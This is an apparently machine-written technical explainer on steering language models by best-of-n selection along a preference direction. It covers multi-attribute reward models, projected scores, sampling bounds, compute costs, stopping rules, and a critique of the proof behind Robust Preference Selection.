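# Best-of-n selection along a preference direction: steering a language model by choosing among its samples

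## What does it mean to pick the best response along a preference direction?

Best-of-n selection along a preference direction is a way to steer a language model without retraining it. A program draws several responses to the same prompt, and a separate scoring model rates each one on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The program then returns the response with the highest weighted sum of ratings. The user sets the weights to express a trade-off, such as "helpful, but keep it short". These weights form a vector, which is called a preference direction when scaled to length one.

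*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of writing a user's preference as a direction. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later used that idea to choose among responses when the model answers. Both groups ran their experiments on Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, or on models built from it, so their results are weak evidence about the systems in use in 2026.

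### From a prompt to a reward vector

A language model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible responses, and each run draws one response from that distribution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this definition. Five runs on the same question may therefore give five different answers, some short and some long. Best-of-n uses this variation by drawing n responses (the candidate pool), scoring them all, and returning the one with the highest score.

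The scores come from a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the classic recipe, which is to take a language model, add a layer with a single output, and train it on pairs of summaries in which a person has marked the better one. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward model's score, x is the text to summarise, y₁ is the preferred summary, y₂ is the other one, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred summary's score rises relative to the other's.

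A single number is enough to rank responses, but it doesn't show why a response ranks high. Length is often the suspected reason. When the summarisation team tested its larger reward model on edits that improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A user who likes short answers can't correct for this, because a single score has no separate parts to adjust.

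A reward model with several outputs keeps the attributes apart. For a prompt x and a response y it returns a reward vector

r(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), r₂(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y)),

with one score per attribute. Wang and colleagues trained theirs by regression: human or machine raters had already given each response a mark on each attribute, and training minimised the squared distance between the model's outputs and those marks. Most of the work on directions uses only two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 100. A high verbosity score means only that the response contains a lot of detail. Whether that is good or bad depends on the user.

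### The direction and the projected score

A preference direction v assigns one weight to each attribute, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to one. The projected score of a response is the weighted sum

v · r(x, y) = v₁r₁(x, y) + v₂r₂(x, y) + … + vₖrₖ(x, y).

With two attributes, a single angle θ sets the direction v = (cos θ, sin θ). At 0° the vector is (1, 0) and only helpfulness counts. Positive angles reward verbosity and negative angles penalise it, so −15° gives (0.966, −0.259), and (0.8, −0.6) is at about −37°. The sign matters when comparing papers. Wang and colleagues trained on directions from 0° to −45°, reasoning that helpful responses already tend to be long, so there is no need to reward extra length. Mao and colleagues ran their main tests from 10° to 45°.

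The direction sets how many extra points of verbosity a user will accept for one more point of helpfulness. At −37° the limit is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3 points. At −15° it is about 3.7, so the second user will accept far more text for the same gain.

A response is on the Pareto front of its pool if no other response in the pool is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If every weight is non-zero, and a negative weight means that less is better, the response with the highest projected score is on the front, because any response that was better in this sense would have a higher weighted sum. Wang and colleagues chose a weighted sum for this reason, since changing the weights moves the choice from one part of the front to another. They claim only that the method covers a significant area of the front.

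### The procedure, with five candidates

The method takes four steps.

1. Draw n responses to the prompt from the language model.
2. Run the reward model on each response to get its reward vector.
3. Compute the projected score of each reward vector on the user's direction.
4. Return the response with the highest projected score.

Suppose n is five and the reward model gives the invented (helpfulness, verbosity) scores in the second column of the table below. The other columns show the projected scores for three users, with each user's winner in bold.

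| Candidate | Scores | 0°: (1, 0) | −15°: (0.966, −0.259) | −37°: (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (70, 80) | **70** | 46.9 | 8 |
| B | (62, 40) | 62 | **49.5** | 25.6 |
| C | (55, 20) | 55 | 47.9 | **32** |
| D | (65, 60) | 65 | 47.3 | 16 |
| E | (50, 45) | 50 | 36.6 | 13 |

The user at 0° ignores length and gets A, the most helpful and longest response. At −15°, A's sum is 0.966 × 70 − 0.259 × 80 = 46.9 and B's is 0.966 × 62 − 0.259 × 40 = 49.5, so this user gets B. The user at −37° gets C, whose sum is 0.8 × 55 − 0.6 × 20 = 32, while A's falls to 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 80 = 8.

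The selected response changes with the angle because the angle sets how much extra verbosity a user will accept for each point of helpfulness. A is 8 points more helpful than B but 40 points more verbose, which is 5 points of verbosity per point of helpfulness. The user at −15° accepts at most 3.7, so B scores higher than A for them. B is 7 points more helpful than C and 20 points more verbose, a ratio of about 2.9, which the user at −15° accepts and the user at −37° does not. A is therefore selected from 0° to about −11°, B from there to about −19°, and C at steeper angles. E is never selected for a user who likes brevity, because B and C are both more helpful and shorter. D is on the Pareto front, but no direction here selects it.

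The best response along a direction v is the one whose reward vector extends farthest in that direction when projected onto the line through v. A large score on a wanted attribute increases this projection. A common misreading is that the winner is the response whose reward vector points most nearly the same way as v. The phrase cannot mean that here, because all the scores are positive, so no reward vector points anywhere near v = (0.8, −0.6), which has a negative component.

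### Why the length of the vector does not matter

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every projected score by that number, so the order of the candidates doesn't change. With (8, −6) in place of (0.8, −0.6), the five scores become 80, 256, 320, 160 and 130, and C still scores highest. Adding the same constant to every candidate's score doesn't change the order either.

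Researchers who fix their weights in advance often have no reason to normalise them. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which presents a reward model with five outputs, ranks ten responses to each prompt by 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. This weight vector has length 1.12, so dividing it by 1.12 would make it a preference direction in the strict sense without changing any ranking. The length-one convention gives each trade-off exactly one vector and makes angles between trade-offs meaningful.

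Rescaling a single attribute, however, can change which response is selected. Suppose the verbosity scores in the example ran from 0 to 4, as human ratings often do, while helpfulness stayed on 0 to 100. A's verbosity would then be 3.2 and C's 0.8. Under (0.8, −0.6), A would score 54.1 and C 43.5, so the user who asked for brevity would receive the longest response in the pool. A direction therefore has meaning only relative to the scales of the scores. Wang and colleagues rescaled every attribute to 0–100 before training their reward model, but a common range does not guarantee that ten points of verbosity matter as much to anyone as ten points of helpfulness.

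### Two places for the direction to enter

In the example, the language model received only the user's prompt. Step 3 applied the direction after the model had generated all the candidates. The direction can also be included earlier, in the prompt that produces the candidates.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow preference weights stated in its prompt, which makes it a preference-conditioned model. In their example, the user asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message) instructs the model to maximise "helpfulness*0.8 - verbosity*0.6". The model's answer is 140 characters long. A comparison model, trained on preference pairs and given no weights, produced 869 characters. This single hand-picked example doesn't show how reliably the method works, but it does show a preference direction steering a model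 without best-of-n selection, since the model wrote only one response.

The direction that goes into the prompt, if any, is chosen separately from the direction that ranks the candidates. Preference-conditioned models usually use single-direction sampling, with the target direction (the one the user asked for) in both places. Mao and colleagues use this as their baseline. Their own method, neighbourhood sampling, puts a slightly different direction into the prompt for each candidate but still ranks the candidates along the target direction. They also gave the prompt with weights to two models that had not been trained to read directions. For those models, the weights are an ordinary instruction, which they may follow well or badly.

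If we leave the direction out of the prompt, it affects only which response we select, and the method works with any model we can sample. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that best-of-n in general needs only the output text, so it works even with a model behind a commercial interface whose weights are unavailable outside the company. It also notes that when preferences change, methods based on training must retrain the language model, while best-of-n needs only a new reward model. Selecting along a direction doesn't require even a new reward model, because the reward vectors stay the same and a new preference takes only a handful of multiplications. The three users in the table above could share one pool of responses only because their directions did not shape the prompt.

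Selection alone can return only what the model wrote. If all five candidates run to a thousand words, the user at −37° gets the least bad of five long answers.

### Not the same as a steering vector

Activation steering also steers a model "in a direction", but it does so by changing the network's internal activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two contrasting prompts, one for a property such as love and one for its opposite, and records the activations that each produces at some layer. The difference between these activations is the steering vector. During generation, the method adds this vector to the residual stream, the running set of values that each layer updates in turn, which changes the text the model produces.

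A preference direction and a steering vector are in different spaces. The components of a preference direction are weights on the scores a reward model assigns to finished text, so there is one for each attribute, or two in most of the experiments here. A steering vector has one component for each value in the residual stream. A 7B model has thousands of these, most of them unnamed, and applying the vector requires access to the model's internals.

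Another difference is that a vector's length matters in steering but not in selection. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales its steering vector to length one, then adds α times that vector at layer 40 for every token, so α sets the strength and direction of the push. Doubling α doubles the push and can change the output, whereas doubling a preference direction leaves the winner unchanged, as shown above. The two methods also carry different risks. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vectors vary considerably between behaviours and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Selection only returns text the model wrote unaided, but it can still pick a bad response if the scores are bad.

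The two approaches target the same attributes. *ORBIT* (2026) steers activations to make responses more helpful, more coherent and less verbose. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) learned separate steering vectors for several attributes at once and kept them orthogonal to limit conflicts. A reader who sees "helpfulness direction" in a paper should check which space the direction is in.

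### Where the idea came from

Best-of-n was first used with a single score. The 2020 summarisation paper used it as a simple way to test what happens when one optimises a given measure of quality. *WebGPT* (2021) used it to produce answers from a model that could use a web browser. The researchers sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest, which required no additional training but more computation at answering time. With 64 samples from their largest model, human judges preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one from the same model 68% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes the reward model here as a reranker rather than a training objective.

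Two datasets from late 2023 supplied the separate ratings that separate scores required. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA had about 200 annotators rate some 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, judging each response by itself. This team is unconnected with the Wang and colleagues of the directions paper. They said they wanted to address the length problem, in which a model trained only on preferences may learn that longer is better. Verbosity correlated only weakly with helpfulness (0.26, against 0.85 for correctness), so the verbosity and helpfulness ratings carry different information.

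To collect ratings at scale for *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers then averaged the four scores into one to train a reward model. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, so ranking responses by it amounts to using a single preference direction, which the researchers chose for everyone.

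Wang and colleagues extended this in February 2024 by letting the user make that choice. They argued that a single score can only reflect the average user's preferences. In their example, three people rank the same responses, and one reverses the order of two of them because of a preference for concise answers. No single ranking suits all three people, but a separate direction for each, over the same two scores, can. Wang and colleagues used best-of-n along a direction during training, fine-tuning on the winning responses. Twenty months later, Mao and colleagues applied it to the finished model's answers.

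Wang and colleagues say that their reward model has ten outputs, the first five for HelpSteer's attributes and the last five for UltraFeedback's. Mao and colleagues reuse this model and report taking the first output as helpfulness and the sixth as verbosity. But on Wang and colleagues' description, the sixth output belongs to UltraFeedback, which has no verbosity rating. The mistake may be only in the write-up, and checking the released code should settle this. If the code has the same mistake, the second axis in Mao and colleagues' selection rule measured some kind of quality, not length.

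## How far does selection move the output, and how many samples does it take?

How far selection moves the output depends on the number of candidates and how much they differ. Two results describe the effect of the number alone. They hold for any score, including the projected score, as long as the candidates are drawn independently from one distribution. Single-direction sampling meets this condition, but neighbourhood sampling does not because it draws each candidate from a different prompt.

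### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate is the probability that the selected response scores higher than one ordinary sample from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain the win rate by considering n + 1 responses, where best-of-n chooses among the first n and the last is the ordinary sample. If no two scores are equal, each response is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this probability, so it is an upper bound.

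The other result measures how far selection moves the model's output distribution. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x, and πₙ(y|x) for the probability that best-of-n returns y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

D(πₙ ‖ π) = E[log(πₙ(y|x) / π(y|x))],

where the average runs over the responses that best-of-n returns and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours responses that the model would rarely write. Researchers try to keep it small because a model that stays close to its original distribution should keep most of its abilities. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

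| n | Win rate, at most | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 |

Both formulas follow from ranks. A response's rank u is the share of the model's own output that scores no higher, so it lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank. The rank of the best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio πₙ/π at that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over selected responses, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n samples, E[log u] is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The win rate is the average rank of the selected response, n/(n + 1).

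The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so selection can make a response at most n times as likely. If a model writes a certain kind of answer once in a thousand tries, best-of-5 returns that kind at most five times in a thousand. A user would need about 700 samples for an even chance that at least one is of that kind.

The win rate in the table is based only on the scorer's own ranking. In the WebGPT experiment described earlier, n was 64, so the bound is 98.5%, but human judges preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time.

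### Why the KL formula is only a bound

Several earlier papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, where 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the selected output is almost always 1, and the true divergence rises toward log 2, or about 0.69. The formula keeps growing, giving 0.81 at n = 5, where the true value is 0.55, and 3.86 at n = 128, where the true value is 0.69. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because half of all ordinary samples are 1 and tie with the selected output.

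The formula overstates the movement because the rank argument treats ranks as continuous. A response with probability one half fills half of the rank scale, and selection pushes the winning rank towards the top of that half. The formula counts this push as movement, even though every rank in that half belongs to the same response.

The size of the error therefore depends on how likely the model is to give the same response twice. If no single response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and that the true win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 below n/(n + 1). For n = 5 these limits are 40δ and 2δ. A model is very unlikely to write the same essay of several hundred words twice, so both formulas are close to exact for long answers, but they can be far off for short factual ones. With the 9-billion-parameter model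 Gemma and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the KL formula was already loose at about 20 samples. Beirami and colleagues saw similar trends when they scored responses by negative length, which amounts to a preference direction that rewards only brevity.

This suggests that drawing more samples does little to help steer along a direction when the prompt has one natural answer. Most of the samples are copies of each other, so the extra ones use compute without giving more options to choose from.

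### The gain along a direction

A win rate of 83% doesn't measure how much better the winner is, which depends on how widely the scores are spread. If every response to a prompt scores between 49 and 51, best-of-5 can't gain more than two points, however often it wins. With several attributes, the spread also differs from one direction to another. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

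Suppose that the reward vectors of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each attribute, and the other entries show how strongly the attributes rise and fall together. The projected score v · r then also follows a normal distribution, with mean v · μ and variance vᵀΣv. The best of n draws has an expected projected score of

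v · μ + eₙ·√(vᵀΣv),

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.16 for n = 5, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.6 for n = 128. The second term is the gain from selection. A direction in the prompt changes μ, and perhaps Σ, before selection begins.

If helpfulness and verbosity each have a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is 0.6, both variances are 100 and the covariance is 60. Along (0.71, 0.71), the direction at 45° that rewards both equally, the variance is ½(100 + 100 + 2 × 60) = 160, so the standard deviation is 12.6 points. Along (0.71, −0.71), at −45°, the covariance is subtracted, so the variance is ½(100 + 100 − 2 × 60) = 40 and the standard deviation is 6.3 points.

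Choosing the best of five samples therefore raises the projected score by 14.7 points for the user who wants helpful, detailed answers, and by 7.4 for the user who wants helpful, short ones. Helpfulness and length usually rise together, so the pool contains few responses that are both helpful and short. The second user would need about 60 samples to gain 14.7 points. With five samples, the win rate is 83% for both users, so win rate alone would not reveal the difference.

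The size of the effect in practice depends on the correlation among responses to the same prompt. In the HelpSteer annotators' ratings, helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of 0.26, but that figure pools many prompts and several models' answers, so the correlation among one model's responses to a single prompt could be higher or lower. At 0.26, the spreads would be 11.2 and 8.6, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. Anyone with a reward model can measure the correlation directly by scoring a hundred responses to each of a few typical prompts and computing the covariance within each prompt.

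The normal assumption is least reliable for large n, because scores on a scale from 0 to 100 are bounded and a model with a limited range of responses may have no better ones to sample. The formula is a fair guide for n = 5, where it depends mostly on the bulk of the distribution, but for n = 128 it depends on rare responses whose scores may not follow the normal curve at all.

### Side effects of correlated attributes

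Selection along v doesn't, in general, move the average response in the direction v. In the normal model, responses whose projected score is t points above the mean have an average reward vector of μ + t·Σv/(vᵀΣv). Best-of-n raises the projected score by eₙ·√(vᵀΣv) on average, so the average reward vector shifts by

eₙ·Σv / √(vᵀΣv).

Selection shifts the output along Σv, which is the same direction as v only in special cases, such as when the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

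A user who selects on helpfulness alone has v = (1, 0), so Σv = (100, 60). With five samples, the selected response is on average 11.6 points more helpful than an ordinary one and 7.0 points more verbose. The extra verbosity is a side effect that appears because the most helpful responses in this pool tend to be long. The table gives the same calculation for other directions.

| Direction | Spread | Gain in projected score, n = 5 | Change in helpfulness | Change in verbosity |
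|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 12.6 | 14.7 | +10.4 | +10.4 |
| 0° | 10.0 | 11.6 | +11.6 | +7.0 |
| −15° | 8.4 | 9.7 | +11.3 | +4.5 |
| −31° | 6.9 | 8.0 | +9.3 | 0 |
| −37° | 6.5 | 7.6 | +7.9 | −2.1 |
| −45° | 6.3 | 7.4 | +5.2 | −5.2 |

In the −15° row, the user penalizes verbosity, but selection still returns answers that are 4.5 points more verbose than the model's average. The penalty reduces the increase, which would be 7.0 points at 0°, but is too weak to cancel the correlation. Average verbosity stays level at about −31° and falls only at steeper angles.

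The 0° direction gives length no weight, so the extra 7.0 points of length are a fault only if the user wanted more helpful outputs at the usual length. In that case 0° is the wrong direction, and a user who knows Σ can correct this by selecting along Σ⁻¹d, scaled to a unit vector, where d is the shift the user wants. For d = (1, 0), this gives the −31° direction and lowers the gain in helpfulness from 11.6 points to 9.3.

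The same arithmetic applies to attributes left out of the direction. If the reward model's complexity scores rise with its helpfulness scores, selecting for helpfulness also raises complexity. An attribute that no reward model measures can shift in the same way unnoticed.

### What n samples cost

Best-of-n generates and scores n samples for each prompt. Scoring more attributes adds almost no work if one reward model returns all the scores in a single pass, but using a separate reward model for each attribute multiplies the scoring work.

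Generating the samples takes nearly all of the time. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, timed generation and scoring on a workstation graphics card. A 3-billion-parameter model took 7.1 seconds to generate a response of about 500 tokens, and the reward model took 0.06 seconds to score it. Scoring is faster because a reward model can process a finished response in one pass, while a language model generates it one token at a time.

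The available measurements of time and memory for a method that selects along a direction come from Mao and colleagues. They ran Mistral-7B-Instruct on an A100-class data-centre GPU, generating five candidates per prompt for each of two target directions. With 100 prompts, this made 1,000 generations. The run took 4.67 hours, or 16.8 seconds per generation, and memory use peaked at 14.7 GB. At that rate, generating five candidates one after another takes 84 seconds, which is too long for most chat users to wait.

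The memory figure of 14.7 GB is probably too low for a complete system, since the language model's seven billion parameters alone occupy about 14 GB at two bytes each. The reward model is also a 7B model and would take up roughly another 14 GB if both stayed loaded.

Mao and colleagues report these numbers to show that neighbourhood sampling takes no longer than single-direction sampling with the same number of candidates. This is expected, because the two methods differ only in a few numbers in the prompt. But both times are reported as 4.6702 hours, and two separate runs of that length would not normally agree to four decimal places. The figures are more useful as a rough estimate of the time per generation than as a test of the difference between the methods.

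Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that when the candidates are generated in parallel, the waiting time hardly depends on n, although the total computation still grows with n. Once the candidates no longer fit in one GPU's memory, the operator needs more GPUs. Sun, Haider and colleagues put the practical range at 4 to 128 samples. The system must also wait for the slowest candidate, which, for a user who wants brevity, may be a long answer that will not be selected.

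### Ways to cut the budget

Abandoning weak candidates early reduces the computation. Sun and colleagues start with a batch too large to finish, perhaps 5,000 responses. Whenever memory is about to run out, they score the unfinished texts with the reward model and drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. This works because early scores partly predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, they scored each text after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have avoided generating about 85% of the tokens and kept the winner, though nobody knows the right cut-off in advance. In their full tests, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that their method reached on one, with a similar waiting time.

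Sun and colleagues used a single score, not several attributes. Their method could rank unfinished texts by projected score, but it may work poorly for verbosity because, after 256 tokens, an answer that will end at 300 and one that will run to 1,000 have the same length.

*Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) filters even earlier, before the large model has written any response. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt in 128 ways. Small "heuristic" reward models then predict the scores that the answer to each rewritten prompt would receive, based on the prompt and the name of the model that will answer it. Only the most promising prompts go to the large model, and the full reward models score its answers.

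This method was tested on up to three attributes at once, chosen from complexity, verbosity and coherence and each scored from 0 to 4, and separately on political leanings. The user requested a set of target scores, such as verbosity 1 and coherence 4, and success meant hitting every target exactly. With one response per prompt, the success rate for one attribute was 24% when the rewritten prompt was chosen at random and 31% with the filter. The filter raised the rate from 4.5% to 6.3% for two attributes and from 0.7% to 2.3% for three. These are averages over three sets of 100 prompts, and for two attributes the difference is smaller than the variation between sets.

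The filter's advantage over random choice shrank as the number of responses grew, and random choice began to overtake it as that number approached 16. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the heuristic models' errors matter more at that point and that random choice gives a more varied pool. Their accounting also assumes that rewriting prompts takes little compute. In the main experiment, the same 70-billion-parameter model wrote both the 128 rewritten prompts and the answers, so the method would save compute only with a much smaller rewriter. They did not test replacing the distance to a target with a projected score, which would be a small change to the method.

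Another approach is to draw candidates one at a time and stop when the best so far is good enough. The simplest version stops at the first response above a fixed threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of responses passes the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average, with a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/w). With w = 0.2, it takes five draws on average and wins 90% of the time, compared with 83% for best-of-5. In the normal model above, the gain is 1.40 spreads instead of 1.16, and ordinary best-of-n would need nearly eight samples to match it. But the output also moves further from the original model, with a KL divergence of 1.61 instead of at most 0.81.

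A fixed threshold is hard to choose because typical scores vary greatly from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) derives the threshold from a penalty c for each sample drawn. The right threshold τ is the score at which the expected excess of a new score over τ, counting scores below τ as zero, equals c. The distribution of scores is unknown at the start, so the program estimates its upper tail from the first few samples and updates the estimate as it draws more. On 200 prompts, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, it reached the same quality as best-of-n with 15–35% fewer samples.

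These tests also used a single score. Once the user fixes a direction, the projected score is a single number too, so the rule should carry over unchanged, though the number of samples would depend on the direction. In the example with correlation 0.6, suppose each draw deducts one point from the projected score and the distribution is known. Under the rule, the user draws about 6.6 samples on average at 45° but only 3.8 at −45°. At −45°, the user wants more of one attribute and less of the other, although the two tend to rise together. Each draw therefore gains less, and the user should stop sooner, even though reaching any given improvement takes more samples.

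Singh and Chowdhury's program groups responses by final answer and stops sampling once it can certify that one answer has more than half of the model's probability. For each answer, it keeps a running bet that the next response will give that answer, at odds that would be fair if the answer's true share were exactly half. A bet on an answer without a majority rarely makes a large profit, so a large profit is evidence of a majority. The user sets α, the highest acceptable probability of ever certifying an answer that lacks one. When α is 0.1, the paper's limiting formula gives about 6 samples for an answer with 90% of the probability and more than 100 for an answer with 60%.

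On 500 mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the certified rule reached 74.4% accuracy with 15.6 samples on average, while best-of-24 reached 71.0%. Most of the improvement comes from combining votes with scores, since the same voting scheme with all 24 samples reached 74.2%. ConSol, an older stopping rule that does not use the reward model, did better under the 24-sample cap, reaching 75.4% with 8.0 samples. With the cap raised to 32, the certified rule reached 76.0% with 19.3 samples, while ConSol reached 74.4% with 8.7. Under a cap of 512, the certified rule reached 78.0% with 196 samples on average, while ConSol reached 74.8% with 12.

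In the same experiments, the rule from Kalayci and colleagues stopped after four samples every time and reached 68.6%. This is weak evidence against the rule, because Singh and Chowdhury set the cost per sample at 0.05, 25 times the highest cost in the rule's original tests.

Singh and Chowdhury used one overall score per response. Even with several scores, their test wouldn't transfer to most uses of a preference direction, because it needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or the output of a program. Two good summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* are almost never the same text, so no summary would hold a majority. For open-ended writing, a stopping rule has to rely on the score, and a rising score doesn't always mean better answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a case in which the score kept rising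 with n while accuracy peaked and then fell.

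## Why draw candidates from neighbouring directions?

Extra samples help little if the model writes poorly for the direction in its prompt. Neighbourhood sampling therefore puts nearby directions, which the model may handle better, into the prompts.

### The preference coverage gap

A preference-conditioned model is trained on only some preference directions and may respond badly to others. Mao and colleagues call this problem the preference coverage gap, which they define as the set of all preference directions farther than some distance ε from every training direction. Wang and colleagues' model was trained without positive angles, so a target at 45° lies far outside its training range. Whether a target at 10° falls in the gap depends on ε, which the definition leaves unspecified.

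*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also finds that such models are weak on some trade-offs. It reports that a model trained on weights from the whole range should cover every trade-off in ideal conditions, but in practice it stays undertrained on the hard ones. Which ones are hard depends on the attributes. These weak regions lie inside the training range, so distance from the training directions is an imperfect guide to where a model does badly.

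The definition hardly applies to two of the three models that Mao and colleagues tested. Zephyr-7B-Beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct were never trained on preference directions, so every direction is in the gap, including all the neighbours. When Zephyr received the weights for 45° or a nearby direction and a request for synonyms of "beautiful", it listed 50 words and added that the "weightage of each synonym may vary". It seems to have treated the weights as a remark about synonyms. Ordinary training could loosely be said to favour an average user, but that doesn't imply that a prompt at 30° works better than one at 45°. Mao and colleagues report gains for these two models too, which coverage as defined can't explain.

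### Robust Preference Selection, step by step

Mao and colleagues' method, Robust Preference Selection, takes a prompt, a target direction v, a neighbourhood size k and an angular radius.

1. Generate directions within the angular radius of the target. Measure the angle between each direction vᵢ and the target, which is arccos(vᵢ · v), and keep the k closest.
2. For each of these k directions, put its weights into the prompt and draw one response.
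3. Run the reward model on all k responses and compute each projected score along the target direction.
4. Return the response with the highest projected score.

In the main experiments k was 5 and the radius 30°. Suppose the target is at 30° and the five directions are spread evenly across the radius. The prompts then carry these weights, which Mao and colleagues multiply by 100 and round:

| Direction in the prompt | Helpfulness weight | Verbosity weight |
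|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 0 |
| 15° | 97 | 26 |
| 30° (the target) | 87 | 50 |
| 45° | 71 | 71 |
| 60° | 50 | 87 |

Single-direction sampling would use the weights 87 and 50 five times. Step 3 is the same for both methods.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how many directions to generate in step 1 before keeping the closest, so anyone repeating the experiments has to find this number in the code. With five directions, the neighbours can spread over the whole radius, as in the table. With 100 evenly spaced directions, the five closest would all lie within about 1.5° of the target, and the method would be almost the same as single-direction sampling.

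In the last phase, which Mao and colleagues call "consensus selection", the program picks the candidate with the highest score, as in any best-of-n method. It doesn't take a vote among the candidates or average them.

### The argument for the method

The argument compares three scores. When the model writes a response with the target direction v in its prompt, T is that response's score along v. When the model writes a response yᵢ with a neighbouring direction vᵢ in its prompt instead, Sᵢ = vᵢ · r(x, yᵢ) is the response's score along vᵢ, and Tᵢ = v · r(x, yᵢ) is its score along v.

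Assumption 1 is that Sᵢ tends to be higher than T, because the neighbour lies in a region that the model learned better. Assumption 2, local consistency, is that Sᵢ and Tᵢ differ by at most L·αᵢ, where αᵢ is the angle between the two directions and L is a constant. Mao and colleagues conclude that the best of the k neighbours' responses has a higher expected target score than the best of k responses drawn at the target.

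In the main text, Assumption 1 only requires Sᵢ to have a higher average than T, which doesn't guarantee that the best of several samples will also score higher. Suppose a neighbour's responses always score 60, while responses at the target score 100 a fifth of the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 52. The best of five neighbour responses scores 60, but the best of five target responses averages about 80. In the appendix, Mao and colleagues therefore make the stronger assumption that Sᵢ stochastically dominates T, meaning that for every threshold t, Sᵢ is at least as likely as T to reach t.

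The proof then takes five steps.

1. Pick any threshold t. Let F(t) be the probability that a response drawn at the target has a target score of t or less, and let Fᵢ(t) be the same probability for a response from neighbour i.
2. By the assumptions, Fᵢ(t) ≤ F(t) for every neighbour.
3. The best of k independent responses scores t or less only if all k of them do. The probability of this is F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₖ(t) for the neighbours and F(t)ᵏ for single-direction sampling.
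4. No factor in the neighbours' product exceeds F(t), so the product is at most F(t)ᵏ. The best neighbour response is therefore at least as likely to score above t.
5. This holds for every t, so the best neighbour response also has at least as high an expected score.

For example, suppose 80% of target responses score 60 or less, compared with 70% from each neighbour. With five draws, the chance that all five responses score 60 or less is 0.8⁵, or 33%, for single-direction sampling and 0.7⁵, or 17%, for the neighbours.

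### The margin that the theorem leaves out

Step 2 does not follow from the assumptions. Assumption 1 is about Sᵢ, the score along the neighbour's own direction, while Fᵢ describes Tᵢ, the score along the target. A response can score lower along the target than along the neighbour's direction, so step 2 also needs the neighbour's advantage to be larger than that drop.

Suppose the target is (0.866, 0.5), at 30°, and the model always answers the target prompt with a response that scores 45 on both helpfulness and verbosity. Its target score is 0.866 × 45 + 0.5 × 45 = 61.5. The only neighbour is (1, 0), at 0°, where the model always writes a response that scores 65 on helpfulness and 5 on verbosity. This response scores 65 along the neighbour's direction, so Assumption 1 holds, but only 0.866 × 65 + 0.5 × 5 = 58.8 along the target. Single-direction sampling therefore gives the higher target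 score. Assumption 2 also holds, since L can be large, and the theorem covers every k from 1 upwards, so this example contradicts the theorem.

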